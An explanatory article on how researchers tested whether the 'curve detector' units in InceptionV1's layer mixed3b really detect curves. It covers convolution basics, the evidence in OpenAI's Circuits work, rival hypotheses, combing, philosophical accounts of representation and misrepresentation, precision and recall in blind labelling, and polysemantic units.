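# Do curve detectors in vision networks detect curves? How interpretations of features are tested

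## InceptionV1 and the units called curve detectors

Curve detectors are units inside image-recognition networks that respond most strongly when a patch of an image contains a curved line or boundary facing a particular way. The best-studied examples are in InceptionV1, a neural network that a team mostly from Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company OpenAI, claimed that these units really detect curves and offered seven kinds of evidence. The essay is part of interpretability research, which tries to explain what the internal parts of a trained network compute.

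Such a claim is not easy to test, because a unit outputs only one number for each place in an image. People chose the word "curve" after looking at which images make that number large, and other descriptions might fit the same images. Knowing how the network computes the number helps show what evidence could distinguish those descriptions.

### How a unit gets its value

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer uses filters to turn one grid into another. A filter is a small block of weights, learned during training and fixed afterward. The layer applies each filter to one patch of the grid after another, multiplying each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant called the bias.

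For example, a filter with three rows and three columns might have the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row and a bias of −10. It is applied to a grey image whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 10 (white). If a patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, with values of 1, 1, 9 in each row, each row contributes (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 9) = 8. The three rows add up to 24, and adding the bias gives 14. The mirror image of that patch, with rows of 9, 1, 1, gives −24 − 10 = −34. On an evenly grey patch of any brightness, the products cancel and only the bias of −10 remains.

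These totals are pre-activations. The layer next applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the activation. With weights w, inputs x and bias b, the pre-activation is z = b + Σwx and the activation is max(0, z). So the 14 stays 14, while the −34 and the −10 both become 0. Later layers receive only the activations, but researchers often look at the pre-activations because these still show the difference between a patch that merely lacks the filter's pattern (−10) and one that contains its opposite (−34).

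The filter in the example is a crude edge detector. Applying it across a whole image produces a map of the places where dark changes to bright from left to right. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel. A unit is one such channel, with the same weights at every position in the image. Much of the literature calls a unit a "neuron". In the second layer and above, filters work on the activations of the layer below instead of on pixels, so each filter has a small grid of weights for each incoming channel. Activity of the lower unit at a given position raises the upper unit's response if the weight there is positive and reduces it if the weight is negative.

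Stacking layers in this way widens the area that each unit covers. The patch of the original image that can affect a unit at one position is the unit's receptive field. For a chain of layers, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁),

where kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l and the s's are the strides of the layers before it, meaning the number of grid places by which each filter moves between one placement and the next. A filter three places wide adds only two pixels to the receptive field if it works directly on the image. If the layers below have already thinned the grid by a factor of eight, the same filter adds sixteen.

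### InceptionV1 and the layer mixed3b

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described the network in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) and entered it in that year's ImageNet competition under the team name GoogLeNet. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Competitors trained their systems on about 1.2 million examples to assign each picture to one of 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Their winning entry averaged the predictions of seven versions of the network over many crops of each picture. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 6.67% of the test images. By the same measure, a single version using one crop of each picture had an error of 10.07% on the validation images.

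The training images had no labels for curves. Training changed the weights in small steps to reduce errors in the predicted category. Szegedy and colleagues attached two auxiliary classifiers partway up the network to pass a stronger training signal to the lower layers, but these predicted the same 1,000 categories. If some units came to detect curves, it was presumably because curves help to tell huskies, teapots and bicycles apart.

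The network begins with ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine modules. Each module has four branches that process the same input in parallel. Three branches use filters of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5), and the fourth takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). The module then stacks the output channels of all four. To save computation, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first compress their input into fewer channels.

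The second of the nine modules is mixed3b, or 3b for short. Its output is a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 480 units: 128 from the 1×1 branch, 192 from the 3×3 branch, 96 from the 5×5 branch and 64 from the pooling branch. The OpenAI researchers count it as the fifth layer, and the first five layers together hold 1,056 of the network's roughly 10,000 units. Units in the first layer respond mostly to edges and colour contrasts. The third layer has units for lines and very small curves, and 3b has units for circles, spirals and the boundaries of objects, along with a few that seem to respond to parts of animals. Units for whole dog heads and cars appear in later layers.

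The layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published determine how much of an image a unit in 3b can draw on. For a unit in the 5×5 branch, the first convolution adds 6 pixels to the sum in the formula, the pooling after it 4, the next convolution 8 and the second pooling another 8. The 5×5 filters of the module below and of 3b itself add 32 each, and the formula's 1 brings the width of the receptive field to 91 pixels. The input image is 224 pixels wide, so the unit covers about a sixth of the image's area at each position. Neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart.

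### The ten curve detectors

Ten units in layer 3b are called curve detectors. Researchers refer to them by layer and number, and have examined 3b:379 most closely.

Olah and colleagues described the units as responding to curved lines and curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. A full circle of that radius would be 120 pixels across, wider than the units' 91-pixel receptive field. At any one position, then, the field can contain only an arc of such a circle, a little over a quarter of it if the arc lies squarely across the field.

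Each unit also has a preferred orientation, the direction of curve to which it responds most strongly. Orientations cover a full 360 degrees because an arc, unlike a straight line, looks different after half a turn. An arc that bulges upwards becomes one that bulges downwards, and different units respond to each. The ten units form what Olah and colleagues call a family, a group of units in one layer that respond to different versions of the same thing, in this case curves at different angles. Even spacing would put the ten units 36 degrees apart, but their spacing is uneven and leaves some gaps. Some of these gaps are partly covered by other units in the layer that respond to curves in two directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors that fill gaps, found with a newer method that looks at combinations of units.

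Two other properties of an image have smaller effects on the units' responses. The units respond more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, as where a red ball lies against green grass. They also respond slightly more when short lines run perpendicular to the curve, like the minute marks around the rim of a clock. The OpenAI team called this second effect "combing" and guessed at several causes but could not establish any of them.

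InceptionV1 also has curve-related units in the two layers below 3b and in the layer above it. Those in the lower layers tend to respond weakly to their preferred curve rotated by 180 degrees, too. The units in 3b do not, which is one reason they make the cleaner example.

Olah and colleagues used the name "curve detector" only for units that respond most to a single arc. They excluded line units, which respond most to a straight contour, and corner units, which respond most to two straight edges that meet at a point. They also excluded units for circles, spirals, S-shapes and hourglasses, in which a curve is only one part of a larger figure. A ring, for instance, contains arcs of every orientation, so each of the ten curve detectors can respond somewhere along it. A circle unit in a later layer can combine their responses, but no single arc should excite it fully. How sharply the units'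 actual responses follow these descriptions has to be measured, because a gentle arc is nearly a straight line and a tight one is nearly a corner.

### How the question arose

Researchers broadly agree that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural photographs reliably develops Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a set of stripes at one angle. As of 2020, they agreed much less about the higher layers.

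In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) listed the main papers on each side of the debate. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2014 that object detectors emerge in networks trained to recognise scenes, and Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a single unit tracked sentiment in a network trained on product reviews. Among the sceptics, Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that ImageNet classifiers depend more on texture than on shape. Morcos and colleagues questioned in the same year how much individual units matter to a network's performance, and Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined the sentiment unit. Part of the trouble was that people lacked clear language, as Olah and colleagues remarked, for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Olah also said in the talk that machine learning had no tradition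 of evaluating claims of this kind.

The OpenAI team wanted to establish whether curve detectors detect curves because it aimed to reverse-engineer a whole network. Olah described two steps to doing this, which were to understand all the units correctly and then to understand the weights that connect them. A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the two units it connects respond to, so a wrong label on one unit would undermine the interpretation of every connection to it. The team accepted that some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. One unit in a later layer, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers.

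Curve detectors made a convenient test case because they are a modest step up from the accepted edge filters and simpler than the disputed detectors of ears, faces and cars. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article from the same project, notes that biologists had already found curve-detecting cells in the visual cortex of animals. Anyone can draw artificial curves with an exact radius and angle, but dog heads are much harder to draw to exact specifications. Layer 3b is also close enough to the input for a researcher to trace the connections back to the pixels. Still, finding curves reliably in natural photographs is a hard problem for conventional computer vision.

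*Zoom In* outlined the argument in March 2020. It was the first article in Circuits, a series in the online journal Distill. A long article on the ten units alone followed in the same series later that year. It divided the claim into four parts (causality, generality, purity and family) that need different evidence. The team had expected to spend a week studying the ten units but spent months.

These are the seven arguments that *Zoom In* put forward:

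1. Feature visualisation: when researchers optimise an image to make one of the units respond as strongly as possible, the image comes out full of curves.
2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet pictures that draw strong responses reliably contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Synthetic examples: the units respond as expected to drawn curves of varied orientation, curvature and background, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
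4. Joint tuning: if one rotates a picture that excites one unit, its response fades and the unit with the next orientation begins to respond.
5. Feature implementation: one can read a procedure for detecting curves off the weights that lead into the units.
6. Feature use: the later units that draw on the curve detectors are ones for shapes that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: a network whose weights the researchers set by hand, following that procedure, responds much as the original units do.

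None of these arguments is specific to curves, and Olah and colleagues offered them as a general toolkit for checking what a unit responds to. The use of dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves (plots of a unit's response against one varied property, such as angle) comes from visual neuroscience. The last three arguments require access to the weights, which neuroscientists do not have for a brain. A separate article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), describes the hand-built network.

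### Similar units in other networks

Olah and colleagues also reported curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, whose architectures differ considerably from InceptionV1's and from one another's. The team found them in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, as well. These findings suggest that curve detectors are not an accident of one design or training run, and that they do not depend on ImageNet's categories.

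Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not yet done enough comparative work. Resemblance between units is weaker evidence than it looks, because units for different features can have highly correlated responses. A unit for fur texture in one network could respond much like a unit for dog bodies in another, since dogs have fur. Olah and colleagues thought a proper comparison would have to characterise the units in each network separately, then show that the same pattern of weights produces them. They planned to compare curve detectors across models in the third of three articles on the family. Distill's page for the series lists the articles on the units' behaviour and on their weights, but not the third.

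## What it means to say that a unit detects curves

People who argue over whether a unit detects curves may be arguing about different claims. The OpenAI team thought this explained part of the disagreement about units like the ten it studied. The team thought it was fairly easy to show that the image reliably contains a curve when a unit responds strongly. A sceptic who accepts this might still dispute the four parts of the team's own claim: causality, generality, purity and family. A further claim, use, is about what later layers do with the response.

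### Six claims in one phrase

Let x be an image patch the size of the unit's receptive field, and let a(x) be the unit's activation on it. Let c(x) be 1 if the patch contains a curve in roughly the unit's preferred orientation, and 0 otherwise. The network determines a(x) exactly, but c(x) depends on a person's judgement. When the team sorted patches by hand, they labelled a patch "curve" only if an arc of about the right orientation crossed most of it, and they needed a separate label for imperfect curves.

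A unit is reliable if a curve is almost always present when it responds strongly. That is, for some high threshold t, the probability that c(x) = 1 given that a(x) > t is close to 1 on natural photographs. This correlation doesn't show that the curve causes the response. Suppose that a unit responds to the hands of clocks, and that every photograph of a clock also shows its round rim. The unit is reliable because a curve is present at each strong response, but it would still respond if someone painted out the rim.

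Causality rules out that unit. It requires that a(x) > a(x′) when patches x and x′ are alike except that only x contains the curve. In practice, removing a curve also removes its edge and the contrast across it, so experimenters have to try several kinds of change. A unit can meet this requirement and still respond to very few kinds of curve. For example, if a unit responds only to thin black arcs on white paper, adding such an arc raises its response, but the unit does not respond to the outline of a red ball.

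Generality requires that a(x) be high for nearly all patches with c(x) = 1, whatever their colour, brightness or texture and across a wide range of radii. It is roughly the converse of reliability, which requires that a high response indicate a curve. The easiest way for a unit to achieve generality is to respond to too much, since a unit that responds to every contour, straight or bent, will respond to every curve.

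Purity requires that a(x) > 0 only where c(x) = 1, even for weak responses and rare images. The OpenAI team defended a looser version, that the units have no meaningful secondary function. It did not count weak responses to straight edges and angles as violations, because it regarded them as a natural extension of how the network detects curves. If the strict version held for every possible image, reliability and causality would follow, because erasing the curve from any patch that excites the unit would silence the unit. But no one can check every possible image, and the clock-hand unit would also look pure on a sample of photographs.

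The purity of one unit doesn't show that a network has a family of curve detectors, because the network might contain a perfect detector of arcs that bulge upwards and no detector of any other arc. The units in a family should together cover all 360 degrees, and their responses should match when a patch is rotated. If unit j's preferred orientation is unit i's rotated by some angle, and R rotates a patch x by that same angle, then the activation aⱼ(Rx) should be about equal to aᵢ(x).

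Even ten faultless detectors would have no effect on the network if all their outgoing weights were zero. For the network to use the response a(x), what later layers compute must change with it, and in a way that makes sense if the response stands for a curve. If later units used the curve units only to recognise fur, the response would affect the network without serving as a sign of a curve.

### The rival hypotheses

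A test supports one of these claims only if another account of the unit predicts a different result. The table lists six such accounts and the claim each would most directly undermine if true.

| Rival hypothesis | Why it fits some of the evidence | Test that could tell it from a curve detector | Claim at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock detector | Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks | Attribution on those photographs, to find which part drives the response; drawn arcs with no clock | Causality |
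| Oriented-edge detector | A gentle arc is nearly a straight edge | Drawn arcs that flatten step by step, since an edge detector should respond most at the straight end; a half-turn, which changes an arc but not a straight line | Causality |
| Angle detector | Two straight edges that meet at a corner can follow an arc quite closely | Drawn corners that become rounder step by step, since an angle detector's response should fall | Causality |
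| Detector of edges with perpendicular lines | The units show combing | Arcs without such lines, and straight edges with them | Causality |
| Detector of one object part | One kind of object may supply most of the strong responses | Strong dataset examples sorted by object; drawn arcs; weights to later units | Generality |
| Unit with a rare second function | A small sample may contain no example of the second stimulus | Large random samples at every strength of response; a search for weights that have no role in detecting curves | Purity |

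Some alternative explanations are easier to rule out than others. A plain drawn arc is enough to cast doubt on the clock hypothesis. Testing whether the units detect edges or angles instead requires a graded series of drawings, because a real curve detector should also respond to these a little. The broader concern in both cases is that the units might respond to any shape with the right orientation. The OpenAI team could not draw every possible shape, so it chose angles as a good test case.

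A rare second function is the hardest possibility to rule out, and Olah and colleagues conceded that their seven arguments do not fully exclude it. Sampling can only put an upper limit on how common such a function is. If a second kind of stimulus made up 1% of the patches that excite a unit, a random sample of 300 of those patches would have about a 5% chance of missing it (0.99^300). If it made up one patch in 10,000, the same sample would almost certainly miss it.

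### Combing

The hypothesis about perpendicular lines starts from a real property of curve units called combing, which is a response to lines perpendicular to the curve. The OpenAI team found combing in the curve units of many networks, including some trained on Places365. Units for lines show it too, as does nearly every unit for a shape built from lines. Biological neurons may have a similar property. When another group searched for the images that most excite a neuron in area V4 of a macaque monkey's visual cortex, one of the best was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards.

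Many curves in the modern world have lines perpendicular to them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. One proposed explanation for combing, the preference for such lines, is that it might help to find the curves. Combing might also let the network use its curve units to detect fur in some contexts. A third explanation is that perpendicular lines may create a stronger change of orientation between the curve and its surroundings than an area of plain colour does. Curves in the opposite orientation push the pre-activation of 3b:379 furthest below zero, which suggests that the unit may need a strong change of this kind.

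Another explanation is that combing is a side effect of a shortcut in the wiring. A curve unit must distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture, so parallel lines next to the curve should lower its response. In InceptionV1, edge units in the second layer already receive negative weights from first-layer units for lines perpendicular to them. Suppose a curve unit has positive weights from edge units perpendicular to the curve. Lines parallel to the curve will silence those edge units, and the curve unit will lose their contribution. Activations cannot fall below zero, so this inhibition is limited to the size of that contribution, and it requires no extra units. The side effect is that lines perpendicular to the curve will excite the curve unit.

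Whether "curve detector" is an accurate name depends partly on why combing occurs. If combing helps the network find wheels and clocks, then perpendicular lines are arguably part of what the units detect. If it comes from a wiring shortcut, the response to these lines is a flaw in units that detect curves.

### Unit 4a:406

Unit 4a:406, in the layer after mixed3b, is even harder to name. It seems at first to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles, which that description doesn't explain. The dataset examples, which show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, suggest an explanation. The OpenAI team concluded that it was better to think of the unit as detecting a circle tilted in three-dimensional space.

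Layer 4a is the first layer where the team found units for three-dimensional geometry, many of them in the module's 5×5 branch. The team thought several curve units in this layer matched particular objects better than abstract shapes. People usually see an abstract curve and a coffee cup as different kinds of thing, and most of the network has separate units for them. Layer 4a is at the transition between shapes and objects, where the team said researchers "have to make a judgement call". The team gave one of these curve units as an example of how subjective interpretability can be.

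This case is partly objective, because "upward curve", "tilted circle" and "top of a cup or pan" imply different responses. A researcher could measure a(x) on photographs or drawings of an arched doorway, which contains an upward curve but no tilted circle, and of a coin lying on a table, which is a tilted circle but not the top of a vessel. "Tilted circle" might also explain the extra responses, because a tilted circle appears in the picture as an ellipse, which contains arcs at several angles. Under the description "upward curve", those responses remain impurities.

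Describing a unit whose responses fall between the candidates still requires judgement. Such a unit might respond fully to cups, half as strongly to coins and faintly to arches. "Tilted-circle detector with a preference for cups" and "cup-top detector that tolerates coins" would both fit these measurements, but they would differ in which responses count as mistakes.

### The frog's bug detector

Neuroscientists met this difficulty long before anyone trained InceptionV1. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded signals from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move small objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere centred on the frog's eye. One group of fibres, which they called net convexity detectors, behaved rather like curve detectors.

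These fibres did not respond to the straight edge of a dark object. The more convex the object's boundary, the stronger the response, until the object was only about half as wide as the receptive field. When the experimenters moved a dark square 8 degrees wide through a field of about 7 degrees, the fibres responded well if a corner went first but not if an edge did. The frog fibres' responses would therefore not have ruled out the angle hypothesis in the table. The response also depended on movement. A fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, but it responded well when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture.

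Lettvin and colleagues admitted that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. When the fibre fires at a dangled scrap of meat, the same recording fits both a bug detector making a mistake and a detector of small, dark, moving things working correctly.

They named what a fibre measures after the quality that excites it most. Feature visualisation is a search for much the same thing in an artificial unit, but applying the rule literally there would be awkward. It would mean including the units' milder preferences in their names, so 3b:379 would be called a detector of combed, two-coloured arcs, although it responds to much plainer ones.

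### The disjunction problem

Philosophers trying to explain in purely physical terms how a mental state can be about something faced a general form of the frog problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, connects this history to interpretability. Early accounts held that a state represents whatever it carries the right kind of information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The dialogue names Fred Dretske as probably the leading defender of these "indicator" accounts.

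Theories on which a mental state means whatever it carries information about leave no room for error. In an example that the dialogue tentatively credits to Jerry Fodor, someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. A cow has now produced the mental state that normally goes with horses. On such a theory, the state means "horse, or cow at night", so it was correct. This is called the disjunction problem, because any mistake can be absorbed into the meaning by adding an "or".

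The same reinterpretation is possible for curve units. If 3b:379 responds to a patch of fur that contains no arc, we can call the response an error, or we can say that the unit detects "curves or fur of that kind" and call the response correct. This choice affects whether the unit counts as a pure feature, which Olah and colleagues define as one that responds to a single underlying variable. They regard a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way as legitimate, but call a unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars polysemantic. That distinction depends on a view about which disjunctions form a real category, and a list of a(x) values does not determine which ones do.

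One well-known reply appeals to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. On the account that the dialogue takes from Ruth Garrett Millikan, pumping is its function because pumping explains why ancestors with hearts survived. The thumping sound does not explain their survival, so it is a by-product. By analogy, a state represents horses if its function is to respond to horses, and it misfires when it responds to a cow. The dialogue suggests that researchers studying a trained network would need to look at what training optimised a unit to do, not only at what it does now. One of the speakers says he does not necessarily think this is the right approach.

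Defining a unit's function as what it was selected for gives only a partial answer for InceptionV1. Training favoured whatever responses in 3b helped to predict an image's category. If arcs helped, detecting arcs is a function of the unit. But if the marks on clocks and the spokes of wheels also helped, then so is responding to perpendicular lines. The rival explanations of combing therefore differ over whether the response to perpendicular lines is part of the unit's function or a side effect, and deciding between them would take evidence about training that the finished unit can't provide. The frog's case is no easier, since in a pond where most small, dark, moving things are bugs, evolution would favour the same fibres whether their function was to detect bugs or to detect small, dark, moving things.

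### Adding use and error to the definition

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), tries to turn the philosophical conditions into something that researchers can test. She considers a system that performs a task. An upstream part of it turns each input s into a set of activations h(s), and a downstream part turns h(s) into an output. The activations represent a property Z of the inputs if they meet three criteria:

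1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Her examples come from language models, but the criteria are easy to apply to curve detectors. If h is the output of the curve units and Z is the presence of a curve, her information criterion resembles reliability, and her use criterion resembles the claim of the same name. Her list doesn't include generality or purity. Her misrepresentation criterion is new, and it explains error by its consequences. Broadly, activations are incorrect if they lead the downstream part to process an input as though it had a property that it lacks.

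This helps us judge the response to the patch of fur. Suppose that 3b:379 responds to the fur and a later circle unit then responds as though part of a circle were there. The first response has had the effect that a curve normally has, without a curve being present, which is a good reason to call it a misfire. If a later fur unit instead makes proper use of the response, "curves or fur" seems the better description. A reader proposes something similar about the cow in a comment under the LessWrong dialogue. The observer was wrong if they confidently expected to see a horse when the light came on, but if they expected a horse or a cow with equal probability, their state meant "horse or cow at night". On this view, a weak response to a doubtful arc need not be an error, provided that later layers give it little weight.

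The solution is incomplete, however, because the later units have the same problem. We can say that a circle unit processed the fur as a circle only if we already know that it detects circles and not "circles or certain patches of fur". Appealing to still later layers postpones the question until the output, where the labels determine what counts as a mistake. But those labels are for objects such as huskies and teapots, not curves. A curve unit's false response to fur might well help the network classify a husky correctly, so success at the task does not show that the curve units responded correctly. Harding allows for this when she writes that misrepresentation typically, though not always, makes performance worse.

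*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects two parts of Harding's account. It does not make misrepresentation a criterion, and notes that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success in a particular task. It also objects to tying representation to one task, since this makes claims about what a system represents less general and so less explanatory. This second objection has some force for curve units. Similar units appear in networks trained on objects and in networks trained on scenes, and if representation were relative to a task, researchers would have to show separately for each task that these units represent curves. But dropping the misrepresentation criterion removes the part of Harding's account that distinguished a unit misfiring on the fur patch from a unit whose meaning is wide enough to include it.

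In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner adopt Harding's criteria and focus on how to gather evidence for them. They warn that a system can carry information without using it. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. To show that a system uses information, researchers have to intervene. On the account of causation that Millière and Buckner favour, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed.

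For a curve detector, that definition applies to two claims. The causality claim is that changing the curve in the image changes the unit's response, and the use claim is that changing the response changes what later layers compute. Interventions of both kinds can mislead. A black arc on an empty background is unlike most photographs, so the unit's response to it may merely reflect how much the image differs from the training data. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one feature is often spread over many units and one unit often takes part in several features, so disabling a unit disturbs more than the function under study.

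Interventions reduce the disjunction problem but don't remove it. They can show whether 3b:379 responds to fur and whether that response affects the circle units, the fur units or both. Where "curve" and "curve or fur" predict different results, an experiment can distinguish them. If the response to fur is real but weak, and slightly useful to later layers, both names remain possible, and a researcher who chooses "curve detector" should also report the response to fur.

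## Whether the units respond to anything besides curves

Purity (the unit has no second function) and reliability (a strong response means a curve) are both claims about how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs. The obvious way to test them for 3b:379 is to collect image patches that excite it and count how many contain a curve. The OpenAI team did this and found that the proportion depends heavily on which patches they counted, because the unit responds weakly much more often than strongly.

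### How often 3b:379 responds

Across ImageNet, the pre-activation of 3b:379 averages about −200 and is above zero for only 11% of patches. The positive values follow an exponential distribution, so each equal step up in activation reduces the number of patches by the same factor. If the fit were exact, about 5% of the positive values would be more than three times their mean, and about one in 22,000 would be more than ten times their mean.

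The team looked at random patches from every part of this range. The strongest responses came from clear curves in the preferred orientation. Weak positive responses came from imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Patches with pre-activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc, though some contained curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Curves further from that orientation produced the most negative values.

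We would expect a gradual decline like this from a curve detector that tolerates some error. But someone who looks at patches in order of response knows which ones should contain curves, and may see curves there because they expect to.

### Sorting patches by hand

To avoid this problem, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled more than 800 patches without seeing the unit's responses to them. The team had divided the unit's range of values into bins 100 wide and drawn the same number of random patches from each bin. There were four labels:

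- Curve: an arc in roughly the preferred orientation crosses most of the patch.
- Imperfect curve: there is a similar arc with at least one serious defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in the middle.
- Unrelated: there is no curve.
- Opposing curve: there is a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

The four groups separated cleanly when the team compared the labels with the responses. Patches that excited the unit strongly were nearly always curves. This is good evidence of reliability, and the blind labelling makes it better evidence than a gallery of striking examples. But at lower levels of response, many patches that excited the unit had the label "unrelated".

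### Precision and recall

Precision and recall help show what the study did and did not establish. For an activation threshold t, the precision of the label "curve" is the share of patches with activation above t that contain a curve. Its recall is the share of patches containing a curve that have activation above t. Reliability is high precision at a high threshold. Recall is closer to generality, since it falls whenever the unit misses a curve.

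Sampling equally from each bin is a good way to estimate precision at each level of response. It can't give recall directly, because very rare levels of response are sampled as often as common ones. To estimate recall, the team weighted each bin by how often its level of response occurs in ImageNet. Strong responses were then too rare to see on the plot, and most of the patches labelled as curves seemed to fall where the unit responded weakly or not at all.

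A unit can look excellent by one measure and poor by the other. Suppose a researcher labels a million patches, one in twenty of them as "curve".

| Response | Patches | Labelled "curve" | Average activation | Total activation | Total from "curve" patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10,000 | 9,500 | 400 | 4,000,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Weak | 100,000 | 15,500 | 40 | 4,000,000 | 620,000 |
| None | 890,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
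| All | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | | 8,000,000 | 4,420,000 |

If only strong responses count as detections, precision is 95% but recall is 19%, because 40,500 of the 50,000 curves are in the other two rows. Counting every response raises recall to 50% and lowers precision to 23%.

Recall is also very sensitive to labelling mistakes. The 25,000 "curves" that drew no response are just 2.8% of the patches in their row, so wrongly labelling 2.8% of those patches as curves would account for all of them. If they are all mistakes, there are only 25,000 real curves, the unit responds to every one, and recall for strong responses is 38%. The table would look the same if the labels were correct and the unit missed half of all curves.

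The OpenAI team said this was why it didn't publish a precision-recall curve, which plots the two measures against each other at every threshold. It attributed the apparently missed curves at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. That seems plausible, but the labelled photographs alone can't confirm it.

### Weighting responses by their strength

The team also questioned whether counting patches was the right approach. If a unit often barely responds, those responses may matter little to the rest of the network. It therefore used a measure called contribution to expected value, which weights each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. If p(a) is the frequency of activation a, the contribution of that level is a × p(a), and the share that comes from patches with label L is

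Σ a × p(a) × P(L given a) ÷ Σ a × p(a).

This is the share of the unit's total activation that comes from patches with that label. The weighting makes a large difference when responses follow an exponential distribution, because the 5% of responses that exceed three times the average make up about 20% of the total. In the invented example, patches labelled "curve" are 23% of those that excite the unit, but they produce 4,420,000 of its total activation of 8,000,000, or 55%.

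For the real 3b:379, the team found that curves and imperfect curves together supplied 55% of the expected value. It considered this a conservative measure and the result consistent with a curve detector. The measure weights activations by size because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of 400 adds ten times as much as one of 40. Strong responses may matter even more than this suggests, for instance where a later layer uses max pooling and only the largest value in a neighbourhood has any effect.

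Still, 45% is a lot of output to come from patches without a suitable curve. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the unit misfire. Attribution images, which show what in a patch drove the response, gave some evidence of labelling errors, since they revealed faint arcs in many patches that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether some of the faint curves were real. The team suggested that the unit was better than a person at finding curves in these cases. That may be true, but it needs an independent check, because if the unit's response is enough to show that a patch contains a curve, no patch can ever count as a misfire.

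The design has other limitations. The team labelled patches for only one of the ten units, and the only labeller knew the hypothesis, though not the responses. A second labeller would have shown how often two people agree about a faint arc. The label "unrelated" also covered everything from blank sky to animal fur, so the labels could not show the most important thing about the unrelated patches that excited the unit, which is whether they had something in common. If the unit has a weak second function, those patches should form a recognisable group rather than the miscellaneous collection expected from noise.

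### A unit that is clearly mixed

The unit mentioned earlier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs is 4e:55, five modules after mixed3b. Feature visualisation produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Olah and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation that the unit detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, such as a pair of round, shiny things side by side.

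By contrast, when the OpenAI team rewarded the optimisation for variety, it still produced only images of curves for the curve units. This is strong evidence that, unlike 4e:55, the curve units don't respond about equally strongly to several kinds of stimulus. It is weaker evidence against a second stimulus that excites them only weakly, because the optimisation searches for the strongest responses. Partly to address this gap, the team also studied ordinary photographs that produced every level of response.

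Mixed units make a network's weights much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues noted that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single connection is effectively 25 connections that one can't consider separately. They thought that mixed units arise because networks spread a feature over many units to fit in more features than they have units. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to separate such mixtures, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applies them to this network.

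### Why the strongest examples can mislead

4e:55 is a fairly easy case because all three of its stimuli excite it strongly enough for a researcher to find them. A unit's top examples often look much more consistent than the unit is. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model from Google that encodes a sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a unit and looked for the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

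The top sentences for unit 221 in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these sets alone would have suggested a clear but wrong label. Across four collections of text, the units that the researchers studied averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

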